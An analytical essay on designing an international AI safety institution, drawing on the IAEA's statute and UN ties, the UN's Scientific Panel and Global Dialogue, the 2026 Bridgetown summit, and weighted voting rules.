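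President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the General Assembly in December 1953. The United States and seven other governments drafted a statute, then brought in four more, including the Soviet Union and India, and a conference of 81 states adopted the text in October 1956. The IAEA Statute required ratification by eighteen states to enter into force, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two superpowers could not have blocked the agency by staying out, even together, if the other three had joined.

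The nuclear test-ban treaty set a stricter condition, requiring all 44 states on its list to ratify it, and thirty years after opening for signature it is still not in force. Its Preparatory Commission nevertheless exists and negotiated its own relationship agreement with the UN, recorded in the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Annex 11 to the report of the 11th session* (2000). If the drafters of an AI treaty require both the United States and China to ratify it, either country can prevent the institution from existing, but if they require neither, the institution may open with no leading developer to inspect.

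The twelve governments that drafted the IAEA Statute also had an early advantage in running the agency. They held twelve of the eighteen places on the Preparatory Commission, which could borrow from the UN to cover its costs and which designated members of the first Board of Governors, the agency's main decision-making body. A state could vote at the final conference even though others had settled most of the important questions before it arrived.

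The General Assembly authorized talks on a relationship agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency on 11 January 1957, according to the UN General Assembly's *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957). By 24 June the negotiators had agreed on everything except the word "primarily" in a clause recognizing the agency as "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy. The final text omitted the word, and the two sides put on record that the agency would have "the leading position in this field". The agreement took effect on 14 November 1957. The same argument would be worse over AI, because several UN agencies already work on it and would want to keep their share of the work.

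The agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), places the agency "under the aegis" of the UN but recognizes it as autonomous. If the General Assembly or a UN council passes a resolution about the agency, the agency must "consider" it and, if asked, report what it did. The agency sends its budget to the Assembly, which may make recommendations on the administrative aspects. The Secretary-General can attend meetings of the agency's Board and General Conference without a vote, and the UN can propose items for their agendas. In return, the agency gained practical help, including UN travel documents for its staff, cooperation on a common pension fund, and a way to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions.

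The UN has very little control over the IAEA. The agency's members fund it, on a scale modeled on the UN's own, and both the Board and the General Conference need a two-thirds majority to approve the amount. A member two years behind on its payments loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the reasons were beyond its control. A state outside the agency can complain about it in the UN General Assembly, but has to join to get a vote on what it does. Joining is fairly easy. Under the Statute, a state doesn't have to belong to the UN, but it must be able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership, and the Board and the Conference must approve.

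The International Atomic Energy Agency reports to the UN General Assembly every year. In 2012, according to a General Assembly record, Canada, acting for the chair of the agency's Board, introduced a resolution that took note of the Director General's statement and recognized the agency's work. Sometimes the Assembly goes further. In 1999 it expressed deep concern that North Korea was still breaking its safeguards agreement (UN General Assembly, *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency*), but North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

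The IAEA Statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that their work required, but only in projects that the agency assisted or where states asked for safeguards, so it did not by itself open most countries to inspection. The general duty came from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Governments could copy the Statute for AI within a year or two, but the new agency would have strong powers and very few places to use them until further agreements put the large data centers and the models trained there under inspection.

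### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors who find that a state has broken its safeguards obligations report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach in reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* explains that some of these steps can happen together. The nonproliferation center VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history up to then.

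The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and cooperate with the agency, and imposed sanctions when it refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran did not comply with most of what the resolutions of 2006 to 2010 required, but it accepted restrictions under a 2015 deal that suspended the sanctions. The Council's pressure may have helped produce that deal, in which case reporting Iran worked slowly and in part.

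It worked much less well the next time. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The Board needed a separate resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, and passed it only on 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against but had no veto on the Board. They and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

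In the Security Council, Russia and China did have a veto, and on 17 September they used it against a US draft to extend the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on Iran (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Eleven of the fifteen members had voted for the draft. The veto arose from a legal dispute: European governments said they had restored the old sanctions in 2025, and Russia and China denied that those governments had the right to do so. In November 2025, the British, French, German and US governments had already asked the IAEA Board for regular reports on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions (UK government 2025, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*). Member states can therefore disagree about whether even a binding decision is still in force.

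The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October despite Russian and Chinese objections, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes such as whether to hold a meeting. Eleven members again voted in favor, according to Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026). But the supporters could get little more than a meeting. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group had called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that the United States said it would instead pursue an independent multilateral panel to monitor the sanctions.

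The veto matters only at the last step of this route. Inspectors can report a breach, the Board can confirm it and the Council can debate it in public, even if two permanent members object. An AI institution with the same structure could do the same, and a public finding that a laboratory had broken its safety obligations might drive away customers or prompt its government to act.

An AI safety institution that copied the IAEA model without changes would be strictest with the states that pose the least danger. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can each veto Security Council action against themselves, whereas Iran had to rely on allies with a veto. The institution could impose its own penalties, but losing technical assistance or shared computing power would hurt a small state that depended on them and matter little to a country that builds its own.

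### A framework convention on AI

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, proposes the two-step treaty method for AI. The convention would set up a conference of the parties and commit states to sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making decisions about its future legitimately. Protocols on particular subjects would follow, with one on public safety as an early priority.

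The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the whole world:

- Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a license, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run systems with a higher but tolerable risk.
- Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until safety methods improved.

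A council of governments would decide where to set the limits, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national regulators and check compliance. In countries without a regulator, it would do the licensing and auditing itself. The design also includes the joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use existing institutions where possible, and suggest taking the plan to UN consultations as well as the AI summits, so its link to the UN is still undecided.

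A core group of countries could adopt the safety protocol first, although the protocol should eventually cover every country. Countries that joined later would then have to accept risk thresholds that the core group had chosen. Developing countries would have more bargaining power if the safety protocol and a protocol on sharing benefits took effect together. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that governments can negotiate on several subjects at once, and that promises to share income from AI are easier to obtain before anyone has earned it.

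The tiers also depend on measuring AI risk, which is barely possible today. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year, and engineers can estimate that chance from the design and history of reactors. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that comparable methods for AI are at an early stage, and propose using the most cautious of the reasonable estimates until the science improves. They also leave open how to persuade states to join and how to check that members comply.

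Their paper describes two possible futures. If AI advances slowly and control methods improve, most regulation would happen through the licensing tier. If AI advances rapidly and nobody can reliably control it, many advanced systems would have to stay in the joint laboratory, which might itself have to limit its work. The pace of AI in 2026 looks more like the second case, in which governments would have less time to negotiate a convention and then a protocol.

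### A platform with a General Assembly mandate

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge proposes starting with a platform inside the UN. It would have a mandate from the General Assembly and build on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and other existing bodies. The platform would coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI, host negotiations, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Binding duties would come gradually, through instruments such as international conventions.

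The group borrows from several older systems, including ICAO's aviation standards, the World Health Organization's emergency procedures, and governments' reviews of each other's nuclear safety. Experts would discuss routine risks, and the most serious would go to senior government leaders. The group also suggests agreeing on emergency procedures to suspend risky experiments or halt a model's deployment. A country's obligations would depend on its level of development and technical capacity, which should appeal to governments that fear the cost of compliance.

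This plan could start quickly, because the office exists and the Assembly can give it new tasks by resolution. It would also give all UN members a say from the start. Its weak point is the move from coordination to oversight. Authority to halt a training run would have to come from the later conventions, and the states whose companies each convention would restrain would have to ratify it. Without those conventions, the platform would be a better-organized version of the UN's present work, useful but far short of an inspectorate.

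Washington may see the proposal as a Chinese plan, though it could otherwise pass as a modest administrative reform. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and China's state telecommunications companies, alongside academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil. It also criticizes export controls and rules made in "small cliques", complaints the Chinese government often makes about the United States.

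### Whether a UN tie is worth having

The UN's universal membership is the best reason to tie a safety institution to it. The 118 states that were party to none of the seven initiatives in the 2024 count already sit in the General Assembly, so a body created there wouldn't have to recruit them. The World Internet Conference group also argues that the UN can mediate between rich and poor countries because nearly every government accepts its Charter. That is probably true for most states, and a safety rule from the UN would be harder to dismiss as an attempt by rich countries to protect their companies.

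How much say states left out of rule-making get depends on the form of the tie. Under an agreement like the IAEA's, the General Assembly hears a report once a year and the organization's own members make all the decisions. Even a seat does not guarantee influence. Natorski found that in AI diplomacy governments keep the decisive role in setting agendas and negotiating, even when companies and civil society take part, and that only a few states are continuously active. A UN tie would help a developing country most if it came with membership of the new body and money to take part.

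A smaller advantage is that a new organization can use the UN's existing staff, conference services, legal procedures and offices around the world. But the agencies that governments might expand have narrow mandates. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, has universal membership and works on the digital divide, but it is a technical agency and does not make general rules for AI, as *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) points out. Its staff could more easily help write a communications standard than judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon.

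The record only partly supports the usual complaint that the UN is slow. The General Assembly took 11 months to create its two AI bodies, while the Council of Europe's convention, negotiated among fewer and mostly like-minded governments, was still awaiting ratification after two years. Getting states to accept binding duties is the slow part, and they hesitate to do so outside the UN as well. WAICO was founded quickly, but founding an organization is much easier than giving it authority over its members' AI companies.

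The veto is a weaker objection to a UN link than it appears, because an organization can report to the Security Council without the Council running it. The IAEA Board, for example, could act against Iran while Russia and China objected. An independent body would escape the veto but would also lack any power to bind non-members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition with its own executive council, concedes that the Security Council's permanent members will join only if it suits their security and economic interests, which is true whether or not the institution is tied to the UN.

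Funding is a more serious difficulty. In September 2025 Guterres proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 percent and abolishing nearly a fifth of its posts. A new Assembly body would have to compete for a share of the reduced budget or rely on donations, which might come from the companies it was meant to oversee. An organization with its own treaty can charge its members directly, as the IAEA does. That protects it from cuts to the UN budget, but many of the same governments would have to pay, and those that want a smaller UN may not want to fund a new agency either.

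A close tie to the UN could make an institution's technical weakness worse. The IAEA's agreement commits both sides to develop common employment standards, as far as feasible, partly to avoid competing with each other for staff. This is sensible for accountants and interpreters, but an AI safety institution would compete with Anthropic and Google for engineers, and could not hire many of them on ordinary UN pay. Governments could lend it experts from their AI safety institutes, but most would come from the few countries that have such institutes. A relationship agreement for AI should let the institution set its own salaries.

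A tie to the UN would make it harder to include Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips but has no seat at the UN. An institution that admitted only UN members would have to exclude it. The IAEA works around this by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. An AI institution could try the same with chip factories. But Beijing and Washington both care far more about those factories than about Taiwan's reactors, and either might refuse terms that it accepted for nuclear power.

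## What the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue do

The UN already has two AI bodies, both of the legal type that is quickest to set up. The Scientific Panel assesses research, and the Global Dialogue is where governments and others discuss policy. Neither can make rules, test models or inspect companies, but they give every UN member the same scientific briefing and a chance to speak, which is more than most states had before. They may also take over the framework for AI risk that Guterres proposed in November 2026, since he leaves office at the end of December.

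The UN General Assembly created both bodies in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. No state asked for a vote, according to the Assembly's record. The four-page mandate, set out in the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers only civilian AI. Neither body may therefore take up the use of AI in armed conflict, which the UN's advisory group had named as a subject that matters to regions absent from earlier talks.

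### How the 40 experts got their seats

The resolution required the Secretary-General to publish criteria and hold an open call for candidates, giving "due consideration" to government nominees. More than 2,600 candidates came forward, according to the United Nations (2026), so about one in 65 was selected. Each candidate had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their independence, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. A conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify anyone, and the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

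The Secretary-General then drew up a list of 40, balancing expertise, discipline, region, gender and countries' levels of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Members can work for AI companies. Their backgrounds include the private sector, academia, civil society, government and international organizations, according to Leila Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington.

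The last step was a vote in the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. The United States, which considers the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favor and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States persuaded very few of its allies. The European Union welcomed the Panel in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined.

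Ukraine also supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without voting against the other 39. Governments can nominate people and lobby for them before the vote, but this procedure gives the Secretary-General most of the power over who sits on the Panel. Voting on the whole list probably suits small states, since a vote on each name would have invited the large powers to bargain over candidates.

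### Where the experts come from, and where AI comes from

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chair the Panel. Ressa told reporters in July 2026 that the members come from 37 countries, according to a United Nations transcript. No country can have more than two of the 40 members, so three countries must have two each and the other 34 have one.

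The United States and China together therefore have at most four of the 40 seats, or 10 percent. Yet they produced 88 percent of the notable AI models of 2025 and have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Few international technology bodies have given the leading producers so small a share of seats.

Nationality is an imprecise guide to a member's experience, though. A Kenyan professor who has spent twenty years in California would count toward Kenya. The limit on affiliation stops Google from having three members, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon could each have two if the members' nationalities differed. The Panel may therefore have closer ties to the American AI industry than its members' nationalities suggest.

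The Panel's members come from 37 countries, so about four in five UN member states have no national on it. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not speak for their governments, so the states without a national have not lost a vote. But a government with a citizen on the Panel can more easily find someone to explain the Panel's report.

### How the Panel writes

The Panel elects its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. It can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Each year it must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. The co-chairs present the report at the Global Dialogue and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, when member states may respond. The Panel works from existing research.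 The resolution does not assign it experiments or model testing, or provide a laboratory for them.

The members released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their appointment. It covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, security, human rights and child safety, and a first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Ressa said the members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures through May. Such a report can become outdated quickly. According to one of its figures, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months.

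Everything in the report had to be acceptable to all 40 members, and Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A finding that survives this process is hard to dismiss as one country's opinion. But evidence of a new danger is usually thin and disputed at first, so the process tends to leave out or soften the warnings that governments most need to hear early. Bengio said that governments want evidence before they act, but that it often arrives after the technology has moved on. Thematic briefs can help if the Panel writes them quickly.

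At the report's launch, the Al Jazeera journalist Gabriel Elizondo asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. He said the US government had withdrawn Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 and had just reinstated them. Bengio and Ressa both answered that recommendations were not the Panel's job. Bengio added that making them would politicize the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

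He is probably right, since the United States had already voted against the Panel's membership. Ressa went on to say that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where the Global Dialogue would meet, but the Dialogue has no power to prescribe anything either. This could continue for years, with the experts leaving decisions to governments and the governments meeting in a forum that does not make them.

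When the Assembly appointed the Panel, the United Kingdom's representative urged its members to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. This modest improvement would require no new powers, and it would help readers judge whether the Panel had left out a claim because the evidence was weak or because two of its 40 members would not accept it.

### Compared with the climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

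The general idea for the Panel came from the IPCC, which assesses climate science. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, already reviews much of the same research as the Panel, and Bengio chairs both.

| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly approves it | The chair and his team recruit the writers, and about 30 governments name advisers | Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected Bureau selects them |
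| Who settles the text | The 40 members, by consensus | The writers, after comments from advisers | Governments approve the summary line by line, with the authors present |
| What developing-country experts get | One co-chair's post, regional balance, and travel money if donors give it | Advisory places for the governments that take part, such as Kenya and Rwanda | Regional balance among authors, and a trust fund that pays for travel |
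| How often it reports | Every year, with briefs in between | Every year, with updates in between | Every five to eight years, with special reports in between |

Line-by-line approval slows the IPCC and lets diplomats dispute wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily call it wrong later. No government has approved any of the Scientific Panel's report, so any government can ignore it without contradicting itself. Without an approval step, the Panel can publish within months, and no state can delete a finding that embarrasses it. That seems the better arrangement for a technology that changes as fast as AI, although it leaves the Panel with only its reputation to rely on.

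The International AI Safety Report is better for technical depth on the risks of advanced AI, because it has a narrower subject and many more contributors. The Scientific Panel also has to cover agriculture, culture and children's welfare. The panel's advantage is political, because the General Assembly appointed it and delegates from countries that had no part in the Bletchley process can question its chairs in the Assembly. Bengio chairs both the report and the panel, so their findings are unlikely to contradict each other much, and governments should not treat agreement between them as fully independent confirmation.

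Support for experts from poor countries is the Panel's weakest point in this comparison. The resolution encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to pay for travel, and requires their contributions to be made public. It promises no pay for members' time. A researcher at a large company or a rich university can often count the Panel's work as part of the job, while a lecturer with a heavy teaching load in a poor country may have to do it in the evenings. If that happens, members from rich countries will write more of the text, however membership is divided among countries.

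### Who speaks at the Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which in practice means companies, researchers, civil society groups and international organizations. It meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The program includes a session for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions.

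The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first session. The Secretary-General's office, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supported them as a joint secretariat.

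Two days is very little time for a meeting of this size. If each of the 193 member states spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take just over 16 hours, which is more than two ordinary working days, before any company or researcher spoke. Much of the substance therefore has to come from written submissions or smaller meetings. The organizers held six months of consultations before the first session and received more than 1,500 written submissions, including some from every UN regional group. Written submissions suit small governments with few diplomats, but they also leave the co-chairs a good deal of discretion over which ones to use.

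The Dialogue cannot make binding rules because the General Assembly, which created it, cannot make them either. Its only task under the resolution is to discuss cooperation and share experience. The only document it must produce is the co-chairs' summary, and states do not sign it or vote on it. Even if every participating government agreed that companies must report serious accidents, no company would have to do so until states put the duty into a treaty or their own laws.

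### What came out of Geneva

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its four themes were AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Guterres also set out four priorities of his own. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists them as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

One concrete result of the meeting was the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, which states and UN agencies launched, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. 5Rights had led the campaign for the coalition, which helps explain its enthusiasm. Still, the coalition shows that a meeting like this can bring together governments that already agree and give them a reason to make a public announcement.

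Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals on safety, recorded in a United Nations transcript. It wanted states to advance five things before the 2027 session:

- shared terminology
- comparable classifications of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that other countries can use
- methods for evaluating AI in many languages

Countries might then come to recognize each other's tests, audits and certificates. A Costa Rican ministry that trusted a test done in Singapore or London would not need to repeat it. None of this requires a treaty, and most of it is routine work that officials could start now.

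In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue aim for a Global AI Governance Roadmap. For its first annex, regulators would work with the Scientific Panel to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, including shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and basic transparency requirements. A co-chairs' summary cannot establish a common framework, because nobody has agreed to the summary.

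The next session, in New York in May 2027, has a stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The understandings would not be binding, but governments would have negotiated them, so this is the Dialogue's first real chance to produce an agreed text. At the same review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. It could in principle end the Panel's work before its members' terms expire in February 2029.

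### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Mia Mottley of Barbados held a one-day Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, ahead of the New York meeting. Global Issues reported that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that autumn, compared with three in 2017. The organizers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior US diplomat and some Chinese experts. The Scientific Panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

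In his speech Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference he described the call more cautiously, as one for member states to "begin discussions" on it. According to allAfrica, he wanted it to cover:

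- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing
- explicit standards and safeguards
- a minimum of transparency
- evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent bodies
- help for every country in applying all this

He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua reported. His list overlaps a good deal with Costa Rica's. New York is the natural place to discuss it, because governments have to hold consultations there anyway and May 2027 falls halfway through Guterres's year.

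Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Keeping it voluntary is a reasonable way to get 193 governments to look at it. But independent oversight of an advanced model requires access to the model, and a voluntary guide gives nobody the right to demand that access from a company.

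National AI safety institutes could carry out the oversight, using common methods. Barbados would then depend on results from Washington, London or Beijing, and would have to hope that those governments published embarrassing results. An international body could carry out the oversight instead, but only with the companies' consent or under a treaty. Guterres's outline works as it stands for terminology, incident reports and help for regulators, but for oversight it is so far only an aspiration.

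The hosts also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although its title refers to safety, the main request Xinhua reported was for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Berliner Zeitung described it as a political appeal without firm financial commitments and wrote that it was unclear which states would formally join. The organizers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so governments did not commit to anything by attending. The participants' ideas for shared regional computing and Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity are also only proposals.

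Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in a video message for a much stronger measure, making agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security a condition of access to markets. The European Union could make this threat credibly because AI companies want its customers. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so most developers would lose very little by leaving its market.

The summit's most useful product for a small country may have been the Panel's brief on AI capacity, published the day before. According to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026), Guterres said the brief showed how countries are closing the gaps in their ability to evaluate AI and check that systems are safe in different languages and cultures. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member at the University of Pretoria, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean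 creoles, but that more than 1,000 languages already have the basis for catching up. Because this kind of testing needs no secret access, a few trained people in Bridgetown could use ordinary accounts to check whether a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Bajan, which the developer might never have tested.

### Guterres's successor

Guterres's one-year deadline will fall to his successor. The Security Council had not agreed on who that would be by the start of December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

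In the Security Council's tenth secret straw poll for secretary-general, on 30 November, 11 members supported Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief. That is two more than she needs, but two of the four members against her were permanent members with a veto. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight members in favor and five against, only one of them a permanent member. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports these figures and says some diplomats speculate that a current under-secretary-general could act as caretaker while the Council keeps looking.

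The Panel and the Dialogue would survive a gap between Secretaries-General, since their mandates come from the General Assembly. The framework is more fragile because no resolution requires anyone to work on it, and Guterres promoted it personally in the last weeks of a ten-year term. A caretaker would have little standing to press Washington and Beijing. A new Secretary-General who needed both countries' votes to get the job might prefer to work on other issues first.

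### What a small state gets

The Panel's clearest benefit is the information it gives to states with little expertise of their own. A ministry with no AI specialists now has a free assessment that no company wrote and no single government controls, and can use it to question a supplier or draft a law. Newsday reported Guterres as saying that the Panel's work would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. That goes too far, because a government with its own AI safety institute can test a model while others read about it.

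Small states have also influenced the agenda. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution, El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue, and Barbados co-hosted a summit whose guest list included the heads of AI safety institutes and large companies. At Bridgetown, Guterres said that the countries most exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions rather than merely adapt to those made elsewhere. These countries now have a voice in choosing topics, but still have almost none in deciding what an AI company may release.

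Three things are missing, of which money would be the easiest to supply. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support both bodies "within existing resources", while the UN is making deep cuts. The resolution also allows AI companies to donate, but publishing their gifts would reveal the conflict of interest without removing it. A few medium-sized governments could pay for a small permanent staff and for members' time with a very small share of their budgets.

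Access to models is harder but does not need a treaty. The Panel discussed Mythos in its preliminary report but had to rely on others' findings about the model. Anthropic and other developers already give selected organizations early access to their strongest systems, and could include a few of the Panel's experts. AI safety institutes could also share their test results. Both arrangements would be voluntary, so a company or government could end them after an unwelcome report. The Panel would need a new mandate from the Assembly to run its own tests.

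Inspection is the hardest function to provide, because only the states that host the models and data centers can allow it. Suppose an AI system caused a failure in several Caribbean banks. Barbados could raise the matter at the next Dialogue and ask the Panel's co-chairs about it in the General Assembly. But neither the Dialogue nor the Panel could order the developer to hand over its records, and no UN rule would require the developer's government to ask for them.

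## How seats and voting rules distribute influence

If an institution could order AI developers to hand over their records, a small state's say in those decisions would depend on how votes were counted and who sat on the council that ran the institution between full meetings. With equal votes, countries that have no AI industry could outvote the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, which would then probably stay out. If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States could decide most things alone. Requiring two separate majorities looks like the best compromise, although who gains from it depends on whether states other than the United States and China vote together.

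### Ways of counting votes

The 118 states that were party to none of the seven AI initiatives in the 2024 count could pass an ordinary resolution in the General Assembly by themselves, because each of the 193 members has one vote and a majority is 97. Important questions require two thirds, which is 129 votes if every state votes, so the 118 would be 11 short. But the Assembly counts only yes and no votes, so 118 would be enough if at least 16 of the other 75 states abstained or were absent. In February 2026, 74 states abstained or were absent when the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel. However, the 118 have no common policy on AI, and most of what they could pass would be recommendations.

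The Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, without a vote. The chair declares a text adopted if no state objects. China's resolution on helping countries build AI capacity passed this way on 1 July 2024, according to Natorski. Consensus formally gives every state a veto, but using it would be riskier for Barbados than for China, because a small state that blocks a text alone has to explain itself to donors and neighbors whose help it may soon need.

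The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes by contribution. Each member gets the same small number of votes, and the rest depend on its quota, the sum it commits to the Fund. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes and China about 6 percent. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but major decisions, such as changing the quotas, need 85 percent of all votes. This gives the United States a veto over those decisions, because the other members together have less than 85 percent.

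A double majority requires a decision to pass by two separate counts. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses one when its council cannot reach consensus. A proposal then needs support from 60 percent of the participating countries and from donors who gave 60 percent of the money. The fund that helps developing countries carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone has a committee of seven developing and seven developed countries. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so four members of either group can block it. Both rules prevent donors from spending the money as they like and recipients from outvoting them.

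Large organizations also limit the number of seats by having several countries share one. The IMF has more than 190 members and 25 executive directors. Barbados shares a director with Canada, Ireland and other Caribbean states, and Canada has most of the group's votes. The director must cast all the group's votes the same way, so if Barbados disagrees with Canada, Barbados's votes may count for the side it opposes. In the Global Environment Facility, by contrast, Barbados shares a seat with its Caribbean neighbors. A shared seat can work well for a small state when the others in the group have similar problems, and it saves the cost of sending an expert to every meeting.

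### What a share of the votes is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, showed this for local government in 1965, using examples such as Nassau County, New York, whose six board members in 1958 had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. A decision needed 16 of the 30 votes. Any two of the three large members could pass it, but one large member and all three small ones had at most 14 votes, so the small members could never change a result despite holding a sixth of the votes.

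The Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would not have enough votes to win without it. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

Suppose an AI institution had three voting blocs: the United States, China, and all other states voting together. The United States has 75 percent of compute, China 15 percent and the other states 10 percent, according to the UN panel's figures for the largest known AI supercomputers. Their shares of the world's population are about 4, 17 and 79 percent.

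If a decision needs the support of states holding more than half of the compute, the United States has all the voting power, because it can pass any decision alone and the other states cannot pass anything without it.

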